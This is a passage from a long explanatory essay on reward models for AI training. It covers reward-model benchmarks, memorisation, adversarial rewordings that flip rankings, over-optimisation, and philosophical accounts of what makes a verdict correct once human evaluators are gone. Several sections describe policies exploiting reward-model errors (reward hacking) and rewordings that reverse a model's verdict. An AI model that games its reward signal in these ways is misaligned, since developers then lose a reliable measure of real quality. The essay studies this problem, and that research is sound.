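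Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, and the best one ranked 70.0% of pairs of answers correctly. When the models had to pick the best of four answers, the highest accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Each prompt came in three wordings with the same meaning, and the model with the best accuracy on pairs put the four answers in the same order under all three only 58.0% of the time. This measure is strict, since swapping just the two worst answers counts as a failure, and random rankings would pass about once in 576 attempts.

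On the same benchmark, an explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a DPO policy used as a judge. Both came from the Tülu 3 project and had the same base model. A developer who keeps only the policy may therefore be left with a worse judge of new cases.

These results concern style, and no person chose the winning answers. A language model wrote each prompt for a particular answer, which counts as the correct one, although people inspected a fifth of the data. RMGAP therefore measures whether a reward model can follow an explicit request, not whether it can predict a person's verdict when the request leaves the style open, as most requests for help with an email do.

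### Shortcuts in the training data

A reward model can do well on familiar pairs for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such reasons by training the same small Llama model 25 times on different subsets of the data. They compared the probability it gave to the correct verdict on a pair when that pair was in the training data with the probability when it was not:

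memorisation = P(correct verdict | pair included) − P(correct verdict | pair left out)

Memorisation is the increase in the probability the model gives the annotator's choice when it has trained on that pair. If the probability is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.6 without it, memorisation is 0.3. The researchers measured this on two datasets, of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, in which users rated the answers to their own questions. They held out all of a user's pairs together so that the model could not learn the user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another.

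The model memorised mostly the pairs that were already easy. In one dataset, users had scored each answer, and the model did better on pairs it had trained on when the gap between the users' scores was wider. On held-out pairs, the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. The training loss helps explain why the model memorised the easy pairs. Widening the model's own score gap from 1 to 3 on a pair it already ranks correctly reduces the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.05, so training keeps rewarding greater confidence on easy pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would memorise the difficult, controversial comparisons and work out the obvious ones.

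In the same dataset, the answers came from 21 chatbots, and which chatbot had written an answer was the strongest influence on memorisation. The reward model didn't have this information, but it could pick up each chatbot's style. People tended to prefer some chatbots, so judging answers by their source often worked. It failed when a usually weaker chatbot wrote the better answer, especially if the reward model had not seen the pair. A reward model used after its evaluators are gone will have to score systems that did not exist when the evaluators gave their verdicts, and the reputations it learned from older chatbots won't help it judge those systems.

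In the other dataset, the model did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in their command of English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment intended to increase the share of less educated people. The model had not learned from other people's choices to predict whatever made these users' verdicts different. The main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

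Reward models are known to take shortcuts, such as favouring long or flattering answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tries to weaken these shortcuts by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. If the two answers differ in length, training the model to score them equally discourages it from rewarding length. The method selects the ties that should most reduce the model's reliance on such features. But deciding that two answers are equally good is itself an evaluative judgement, so once the evaluators are gone, a developer has to find ties among their old verdicts or let someone or something else make that judgement.

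### Rewordings that reverse a verdict

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for small wording changes that reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. The researchers started with pairs that the model ranked correctly. They identified the words that most affected each score, had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. In one pair, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model at first scored an answer suggesting breathing exercises above one expressing pleasure that the user enjoys alcohol. After a light rewording of both, it scored the second higher.

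The study covered four reward models, including two of the strongest public ones. It shows that such rewordings exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched until they found one. Zhou and Li reworded the request rather than the answers, but their figures are a better guide to what happens without a search.

In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a claim to the worse one that it was helpful and safe. They treat these additions as leaving the substance unchanged, which is debatable, since a person might reasonably think less of a correct answer that comes with a warning not to trust it.

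To repair the damage, they trained a small additional network to adjust the scores, using features extracted from the reward model's internal activations. On Anthropic's pairs, this restored the right ranking for 81% to 95% of the added phrases in the two strong models, but for only 21% to 33% of the rewordings. The repair can reuse the original human labels if people would not change their verdicts after the rewording. Errors caused by phrases that someone thought to test are easier to fix than errors caused by rewording, and a policy in training can produce any of the countless ways of saying the same thing.

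### Over-optimisation

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes without understanding the model. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This would have required a huge number of human verdicts, so they replaced the evaluators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised against the smaller models, and treated the large model's scores as the true measure of quality.

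They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n selection, in which a finished system writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the change in real quality R:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

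The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n selection. Real quality R peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, so d = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so reaching d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 16 gives an R of about 0.99. With these invented numbers, a developer who uses the reward model to choose among a few answers stays well below the point where real quality starts to fall.

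Reinforcement learning can go much further. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, real quality peaks at d = e, about 2.7, where R is about 1.36. By d = e², about 7.4, R has fallen back to zero, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. The smaller reward model's own score can keep rising throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the peak has passed. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more labels improved results, but neither removed the problem.

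Using a large reward model in place of people made the experiment possible but limits its conclusions. The large model may share weaknesses with the small ones, such as scoring long answers too highly, and the experiment would count an answer that exploited a shared weakness as a real improvement. With human evaluators, the decline could start earlier. The large model also scored every answer, however far it was from the starting point, which absent evaluators cannot do.

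### Correcting the reward model with old labels

The usual way to stop the decline is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers, as the Llama 2 team did in stages. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a method that needs neither new labels nor new answers. They observe that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is generally not the best fit for the answers the policy gives later. This is true even with unlimited labels on the starting model's answers, because a network that cannot reproduce human judgement exactly has to be more accurate on some answers than on others.

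Their method, called off-policy correction, retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = [P_now(chosen) × P_now(rejected)] / [P_start(chosen) × P_start(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 6. If it is a tenth as likely to write each answer, the weight is 0.01. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues alternate between many policy updates and one round of retraining. They report better results than standard RLHF and DPO on summarising posts and on a chatbot task.

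Reweighting the old preference pairs is useful when evaluators are absent, but it only makes better use of the judgements they left behind. If the policy starts inventing legal citations and no old pair contains one, no weighting will reveal what the annotators thought of invented citations. The method still applies in theory, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, but the weights can then become enormous and the result can depend on a handful of pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that loosens in proportion to the largest weight.

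The method also assumes that people's verdict on a given pair stays the same, so the probability that they prefer the chosen answer cancels out of the full formula. The correction can therefore help predict how the annotators would judge new answers by their old standards, but it can't revise those standards.

### Why high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out pairs. Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that, for a given distribution of training data, a low enough error guarantees low regret in a policy trained on the model's scores. Regret is the gap in real value between the best policy available and the trained policy. They also showed, however, that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that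 error can lead to high regret.

A reward model could score every answer correctly except one that just repeats "this is guaranteed to work", which it scores highest. If one in 10,000 answers in the data is like this, a test on 1,000 pairs has about an 82% chance of not including any, yet a policy that maximises the score will give that answer every time. An average error well below one in 10,000 would rule out this flaw, but if the answer appeared once in a billion, the developer would need a far lower error to rule it out.

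In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with a finite number of possible states, each of which people value between 0 and 1. A developer checks that an agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states, then lets the agent optimise without limit. The agent's values are catastrophic if optimising them drives human value down to the worst level possible. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the check whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, because one wrong state can be enough to make the agent's values catastrophic.

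Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. One model of optimisation in the paper multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × the agent's value), where k is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the expected value to people falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to about 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50, while the agent's own expected value rises from 0.75 to nearly 1. Ten switches would give 1,024 states, and the agent would have to be right about every one of them to avoid catastrophic values.

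The check can be less strict if people would be fully satisfied with many states. If 100 of the 1,024 states were perfect, catastrophic values would have to be wrong about at least 101 states, because the agent would have to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one. Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world in which small differences in value don't count as disagreement. They find that catastrophic values can pass in this world however strict the check is.

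In a related theorem from 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described human value as a set of attributes and found conditions under which optimising any measure that omits one of them is catastrophic. This happens because the attributes compete for limited resources. If answers have a maximum length and the score rewards courtesy and detail but not accuracy, a strong optimiser will cut sentences that qualify or correct a claim to make room for more courtesy and detail. Cross and colleagues add that even a measure that responds to every attribute can fail if it combines them badly.

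These theorems show what can happen, but they do not estimate how often ordinary training produces a reward model with a catastrophic mistake, and real policies do not optimise without limit. But the mistake doesn't have to be deliberate. A reward model that is wrong about 0.1% of a million possible answers is wrong about a thousand of them, and the policy needs to find only one that outscores every good answer. Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation and not rely only on checks before deployment. One way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of options. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is dangerous, a maximiser picks it every time, while a quantiliser choosing from the top 10% picks it once in 100 attempts on average.

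### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

Developers have changed how they use learned rewards in response to problems like these. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1 to reason, because they were costly and could be exploited. For its later V4 model, it replaced scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics. Agnihotri and Kapoor wanted to know whether a frozen judge could stay reliable while a policy trained against it.

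Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a mathematical solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. They asked the question with its two options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities with a two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 solutions from four other models, each marked right or wrong using an answer key. The fitted formula changes a raw probability of 50% to about 36%. They then froze the judge and used it to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

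In 100 training steps, the policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge also stayed fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the solutions it gave a probability of 0.8 were correct, and similarly for other probabilities. Over the 25,600 solutions the policy produced in training, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 7.4 percentage points. The judge was slightly too cautious throughout. The gap did not grow during training, though it would have if the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

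This result shows that a frozen judge does not always fail as soon as a policy trains against it, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was much larger than the policy, and the training was short. The result also comes from a single run, with a judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company built. When they trained the policy only on problems it usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving solutions an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The judge read computer code without running it, and when its unadjusted probability for a code answer was above 0.9, the answer was correct only 74% of the time. A scalar model trained on 26 million preference pairs also beat the judge on two benchmarks of preference pairs, so a model that is better at judging whether an answer is correct is not necessarily better at ranking pairs of answers.

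Agnihotri and Kapoor needed answer keys to calibrate the judge, to check that the calibration lasted, and to discover the judge's overconfidence on hard problems. The repair they suggest also needs one, since it involves recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to such problems. If the question is whether an email is tactful, the only answer key is what people say about it. A developer could calibrate a reward model on old human verdicts and freeze it, but without new verdicts they couldn't tell whether an average score of 0.28 meant that people would have approved of 28% of the new emails or 17%.

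While evaluators are still available, a developer can test this directly by freezing the reward model, training a policy against it for much longer than 100 steps, and asking people to judge the results. The developer could then use those judgements, instead of a larger reward model's scores, to find where real quality peaks. The finding would apply to that policy and that amount of training, and a later developer with a stronger policy and no evaluators would have to guess how far it still held.

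## What makes a verdict correct when nobody is left to give it

A developer who can no longer reach the annotators can still get the reward model's score for a new email, but asking whether that score is right assumes that something makes it right or wrong. While the annotators were available, their own answers seemed to do that. Without them, there are two questions that philosophers usually treat separately. The first, about meaning, is what determines whether a word such as "cruel" applies to a new case when people have applied it to only a limited number of cases. The second, about value, is what makes a cruel answer worse than a kind one, if it is worse, and whether that stays true when nobody is left to think so.

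### Kripke's sceptic

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle about addition that he had drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has just misused her own word, because by "plus" she always meant a different function, "quus":

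x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there are always numbers larger than any that a given person has added.
2. All the sums the woman has done fit quus as well as they fit plus.
3. If she meant plus, some fact about her makes that so. The fact must pick out the correct answer to every sum, including 125 for this one. It must also show why she is justified in answering 125 and isn't just guessing.
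4. No fact about her does both.
5. So there is no fact that she meant plus. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word.

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125 but doubts that a speaker's word "plus" ever stood for the function that gives this result. He allows her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind, so if she can't find a fact that settles what she meant, she hasn't simply forgotten it. Kripke calls the conclusion that no such fact exists "insane and intolerable", but it is hard to say which premise is false. She might point to an instruction she learned at school, such as "add the columns and carry the one". The sceptic will reply that "carry" could have meant "carry, unless a number is 57 or more".

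### From sums to labels

The same argument works for labels. Suppose annotators have marked 50,000 messages, all written by people, as cruel or not cruel. Call a message "quuel" if a person wrote it and it is cruel, or if a machine wrote it and it contains a swear word. Every label fits both concepts. A chatbot then tells a widower, politely and accurately, that his wife would have lived if he had called a doctor an hour sooner. The message is cruel but not quuel, and nothing in the labels shows which concept the annotators were using.

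Many different ways of labelling all the possible messages fit the labels annotators have given. If each message gets one of two labels and annotators have labelled 10 of 13 possible messages, the other three can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all of which fit the data. With a million possible messages and 50,000 of them labelled, there are 2^950,000 ways. More labels reduce this number, but it falls to one only when annotators have labelled every message.

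Writing the rule down, as a rubric does, leaves the same gap. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. Their example is the "flying wedge" in American football, which teams began to use in the 1890s. Players formed a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. This broke no rule, but rule-makers banned it because it was dangerous and dull and left little room for skill, which no rule mentioned. People had been reading the rules in light of values outside them. A longer rubric can exclude a misreading that someone has thought of, as the ban excluded the wedge, but someone still has to notice that the next misreading defeats the rubric's purpose.

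*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as the finite history of use. It points out that good results on a test of new cases do not prove that a model has learned the rule, since the test only adds more cases to the history.

### Dispositions

An obvious reply is that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, even for numbers she had never added. A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, "cruel" applies to the chatbot's message if the annotators would have called it cruel. Reward models are trained to predict this kind of disposition.

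Kripke has two objections. First, a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, and her dispositions determine what she means, then her wrong answers count as correct. The annotators in the earlier example who chose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one would also be right by definition.

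A reward model scores any text that fits into its input, so its dispositions cover far more cases than a person's, but the second objection still applies. Kripke objects that a machine that embodies addition can malfunction. Nothing in the machine alone determines which outputs are malfunctions, because that depends on what its designer meant it to compute. Likewise, if a reward model gives its highest score to "this is guaranteed to work", that is a mistake only by a standard outside its weights.

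Defenders of the reply can count only verdicts given in good conditions, by people who are rested, attentive and well-informed. They then have to say which conditions are good without defining them as those in which people answer correctly, because that would assume what they set out to explain.

### Natural concepts and a learner's bias

Plus also seems a less artificial function than quus. In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that things that share a universal "have not just joined a single class" but literally have something in common. He thought some properties are more natural than others, whether or not universals exist. His answer to Kripke was that when a person's use of a word fits two possible meanings, the word means the more natural one.

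Kripke had already rejected a similar appeal to simplicity. Simplicity can help an observer choose between two hypotheses about what the woman meant, but only if there is a fact about what she meant. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because it treats naturalness as part of what determines meaning, not as evidence of a meaning determined by something else.

This works better for "plus" than for "cruel". Teasing a shy child, withholding a painkiller and sending an accurate letter on the wrong day have little in common physically, but beings who care about suffering and humiliation see them as the same kind of act. If the concept is natural only to such beings, a machine would need to share their concerns, or model them well, to apply the concept to new cases as they would.

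In machine learning, the counterpart of naturalness is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend its data in some ways and not others. Every learner needs some bias, because otherwise the 2^950,000 patterns would all be equally good. But biases differ between learners, and the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data disagreed about freedom and love. A model's bias therefore explains why it extends the labels as it does, but doesn't show that the extension is correct.

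Giving a model the right bias is hard even when everyone can define the target. Barman and colleagues report that models add numbers almost perfectly up to the length seen in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it.

They are also mistaken in claiming that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. The sceptic's puzzle is about a woman who gets the sum right. The same puzzle would arise for a model that added numbers of every length perfectly, and a child who loses track partway through a long sum may still mean addition. The collapse is ordinary evidence about what these networks learned, like the measured failures of reward models on new cases.

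Barman and colleagues also reject an appeal to "learning in the limit", in which a learner sees more and more examples until it settles on a rule for good. Even a learner that has settled on the right rule cannot tell from finitely many examples whether a later one will overturn it. A frozen reward model receives no more examples, so there is no guarantee that it ever settled on the right rule.

### Correction by other people

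Kripke himself answers that no fact about the woman in isolation makes 125 correct. She belongs to a community whose members compare answers and correct each other, and they say she means plus as long as her answers generally agree with theirs.

Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, also gives other people an important role, but thinks that rules are real and that people do follow them. He starts with a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors, whatever their colour. A trainer could teach it to make the sound "troor" when it sees one. The pigeon can track the pattern reliably without being able to think about triangularity, so it isn't trying to get triangles right. People who hunt or build together need to think about kinds of things, since they have to agree on what they are looking for. They also teach each other, and when two of them classify something differently,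 they assume that at least one has made a mistake.

Pettit grants that people mostly apply words out of habit. He compares them to a cowboy who follows the herd and steps in only when an animal strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato finds out when they bite into it, and then looks more carefully. A frozen reward model, by contrast, responds to a pattern it learned from the labels, and no later event can lead it to change its standard. A generative reward model may correct itself partway through a critique, but it starts the next one with the same weights.

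Barman and colleagues argue that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The difference is greater for a reward model without evaluators, because the old labels it learned from are also the only thing anyone can check it against.

If the annotators have left but other speakers remain, the practice continues. A nurse who sees the chatbot's message to the widower can say that it is cruel, and a developer can add her verdict to the data. If no speakers remain, then on Kripke's view nothing would make one new application of "cruel" more correct than another. On Lewis's view, however, the word's meaning can already cover cases that arise after its last user has died, just as a rock can be triangular when nobody is there to call it triangular.

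Latin suggests that both views are partly true. It has had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, but anyone who translates *gladius* (sword) as "bridge" is still wrong. It is less clear whether *navis* (ship) also covers a spacecraft. The Romans' use of the word may never have settled that, in which case people who write Latin today have to decide.

### Whether the argument proves too much

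If the sceptic is right, nothing in an annotator's past made "cruel" her concept rather than "quuel", so she has no concept for the reward model to get wrong. Her verdict on the chatbot's message then has no better foundation than the model's. Anyone who uses Kripke's argument against reward models has to explain why it doesn't count equally against people.

One explanation appeals to the community, but a community's history is finite too. Everything English speakers have ever said about sums fits both plus and some version of quus. Unlike a frozen record, the community can answer new sums. But if its answers are correct because it gives them, the community as a whole can never be wrong, and most people believe that whole communities have been wrong about cruelty.

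Labels on past cases do not determine the verdicts on new ones, so something else has to. In people, this includes a shared human nature, years of teaching and a lifetime of being corrected, while in a reward model it includes pretraining and the design of the network. These different influences might lead to the same verdicts on new cases, and a developer can test whether they do by asking people, but only while there are still people to ask.

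### Evaluators as witnesses

Even if the chatbot's message is clearly cruel, we can still ask what makes it worse than a kind one. Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks or feels. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) gives the example of slavery, which was immoral when many people accepted it and would remain so even if everybody came to accept it.

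For a realist, the evaluators made fallible judgements about facts that did not depend on them, and a reward model is evidence about those facts because it summarises the judgements. The evaluators' deaths do not change the facts, just as the deaths of the astronomers who recorded an eclipse do not change its date. The summary can even be more reliable than any of the evaluators. If 101 evaluators each have a 60% chance of being right about a question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias reduces each evaluator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

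The philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to worry about shared bias. People care about their children and resent cheats at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Moral realists believe there are moral truths independent of this history. If those truths played no part in natural selection, it would be a remarkable coincidence for human values to match them. If selection favoured people who could perceive them, realists need to show how, since caring for children helps a family line survive whether or not it is good. Realists have replied, for instance, that survival really is good, or that reasoning can correct what evolution supplied. They need at least one such reply to work before they can treat the labels as evidence of moral truth. The reward model can't help them decide whether one does, because everything in it comes from human judgements and human text.

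Moral realism also makes the reward model replaceable. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, notes that if there are moral facts, a superintelligent AI would be more likely than people to discover them. The annotators' old labels would then be weak evidence compared with the AI's own findings. But people might not like those findings. Conitzer imagines the AI concluding that humanity should gradually die out and make way for a society of lizards. Someone who wants to preserve what the annotators cared about may not want an AI that follows the moral facts instead.

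A thought experiment that Richard Routley published in 1973 seems to support realism. The last man alive sets about destroying every animal and plant he can. No other human is left to suffer from it, but most people think he does something wrong. Routley was arguing against the assumption that only human interests matter. A realist can say that what the man destroyed had value whether or not anyone was there to enjoy it. If so, a frozen reward model's low score for the destruction could still be accurate, even if the model gave it after the man's death.

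### Value as a response

The people who condemn the last man are themselves alive and reacting to his story, so the case does not rule out theories that explain value by people's reactions. Philosophers call these theories response-dependent, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives their general form:

x is P if and only if, for any being i of sort B, if x were presented to i under conditions C, i would respond in manner R

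For redness, B could be people with normal sight, C daylight and R the experience of seeing red. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and ideal conditions to mean being as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible.

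On this view, a reward model approximates the responses that make things good, perhaps poorly. An annotator who spends a minute on two emails is far from fully acquainted with what it would be like to receive them. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that response-dependent theorists rarely count all our actual responses. They need to explain why they privilege some over others. If they ignore hasty responses because those are often mistaken, they seem to assume some truth about value that those responses got wrong.

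Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis and Johnston, proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One of his examples is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable to that extent. If such principles are valid, all rational beings who reason by them will have the same desire. The original evaluators would then matter much less, since anyone who reasoned correctly could take their place. Smith admits that the principles may not be valid. In that case, every claim that an act is right is strictly false, unless people revise what they mean by "right", perhaps by making it relative to different groups.

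If Vallentyne's formula covers only existing beings, it becomes true of everything when there are no beings of sort B, just as "every unicorn in London is asleep" is true because there are no unicorns in London. The last man's act of destruction would then count as both good and bad, because with nobody left it is trivially true that every existing person would approve of it and that every existing person would disapprove. To avoid this, the theory has to refer to people who are absent.

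### Tying value to the people who actually existed

Response-dependent theories have a related problem even while people exist. Suppose a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, even on full reflection. If value is whatever people would approve of, the drug would make cruelty good. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies this kind of result, but he admits that "it comes too close for comfort".

A common remedy is to treat "we" in Lewis's definition as a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. The name "Maria" is rigid, but "the tallest annotator" is not, since it would pick out someone else if the company had hired differently. If "we" is rigid, good things are those that actual people, with the dispositions they have now, would value. Cruelty then stays bad in the world with the drug, because the standard is how undrugged people respond to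 it.

If the definition also fixes the time at which people's dispositions count, things can still be good or bad after those people are gone. The last man's act of destruction is bad because we, in the present, would disapprove of it if we imagined it fully. This theory suits a frozen reward model better than any other theory does, because its standard is also fixed. The model approximates the dispositions its evaluators had, and that remains its standard after they die, although nobody can then check how closely the model matches it.

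The main objection is that the remedy is parochial. Drugged people could tie the word "good" to their own responses and conclude that undrugged people are wrong about cruelty. Each side would be right in its own sense of the word, and the theory gives no reason to favour either. *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* raises the underlying question of whether morality would be different if human emotions were. Defenders of the rigid theory can answer no, but that answer depends only on whose responses the word "good" refers to. They can reply that everyone has to judge with the dispositions they have.

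It is also unclear which year's dispositions should set the standard. If people in 1700 had tied value to their own dispositions, many would have counted slavery as acceptable. A defender may reply that they too would have condemned slavery if they had fully imagined being enslaved. That may be true, but then the theory avoids the wrong answer because it assumes ideal conditions, not because it fixes a date. Unless there is some independent reason to think people's dispositions were better in 2026, the fact that a company froze its reward model that year does not justify using that year's dispositions.

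Then someone has to decide which people count. Lewis lists who "we" are among the five questions his definition raises, and *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes the failure of people's responses to converge as a recurring problem for such theories. If Vallentyne's "any being" includes everyone, a single dissenter stops something from being a value. If each group has its own values, a reward model that pools the groups may not approximate any group's values. In the earlier example of pooled rankings, the fitted model put the three answers in an order that no annotator held.

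In other response-dependent theories, correctness depends on whether a response is warranted, instead of whether people would have it. *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* points out that people can argue about whether slavery ought to make them angry, and that this kind of theory leads to relativism only if the two sides' reasons cannot be rationally compared. Basing correctness on warrant makes it less important whose responses are used. It also makes the labels less informative, because they record which answers annotators preferred but not whether the preference was warranted.

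### Value from a standpoint

Street, who raised the evolutionary problem for realists, is a constructivist. On her view, things are valuable only from the standpoint of someone who already values something. A verdict is true for a person if it follows from her values and the other facts. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and the vaccine works, she has a reason to get vaccinated, whether or not she realises it. An annotator who prefers the email with the invented excuse has made a mistake if her own values, taken together, put honesty first.

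On this view, if no valuers are left, there is no longer a standpoint from which verdicts can follow. It remains true that certain verdicts followed from the annotators' values, just as certain moves were legal in a board game that nobody plays any more. A reward model might still predict those verdicts correctly, but it would be a *relic*, because its scores would have no bearing on what anyone has reason to do. If other people hold the annotators' values, though, the scores can help them work out what follows from those values, so the model becomes an approximation again.

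An AI system trained on the scores might also come to have values of its own, if such a system can have them. Street's theory would then apply to those values, including any the system acquired through the reward model's errors. If it valued long answers for their own sake, it would have a reason to write them, even though the annotators only wanted thorough ones. An auditor who failed the system for this would be applying a standard that perhaps nobody still held.

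The last man is a problem for constructivism. If he values destruction and is perfectly consistent about it, he makes no mistake by his own standards. People who hear the story can condemn him by theirs, but they cannot say he has overlooked anything. Street accepts the same conclusion about a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torture. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject the theory.

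### Humans aligned with ants

Theories that appeal to what people would approve of assume that every new case has an answer. Conitzer casts doubt on this in a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. The first group build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but don't know what to do when a disease arrives. Another group get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ant colonies to have more to kill. A third may take only actions that ants could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal.

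In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies everything the ants have communicated and decides what they would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, because ants that understood relativity would have to differ from actual ants. If the Council abandoned the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

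The ants in the memoirs are alive but unable to judge, so the Council's difficulty can arise even when nobody has died. Realists can avoid it by asking what is good for the ants and treating the ants' behaviour as part of the evidence. A response-dependent theory cannot avoid it this way if the ideal conditions would turn the ants into other creatures, because the responses would then no longer be the ants' own.

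How far this applies to people depends on how much better than ants they are at extending their concepts. People can study physics, argue about what "cruel" means and expect the word to apply to acts that nobody has yet imagined. Conitzer considers whether even a superintelligent AI would be close enough to humans that they could, with a lot of effort and help, weigh in usefully. He doubts it, and mentions that quantum physics still defies human intuition after a century.

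The request for an extension that one AI agent sends to another is a much easier case. The annotators could have judged it after a short explanation, so there is probably a fact about what they would have said, and a reward model can be right or wrong about it. If an AI one day has to choose between options that no human could grasp even with help, the reward model would still score each option, but there may be no fact about what the annotators would have said. Tying value to actual people would not supply one, because they never had a disposition to respond to those options.

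## What happens when values change after the labels stop

An annotator who rewarded an invented excuse in an email may later change her mind, and her children's generation may disagree with hers about more serious matters. A frozen reward model will keep giving the same scores. That is an advantage only if the later judgements are worse, so anyone who wants to update the model has to know which changes it should follow.

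### The same patients a week later

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their minds over a few days. They showed members of the public pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, in a new layout each time so that participants would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

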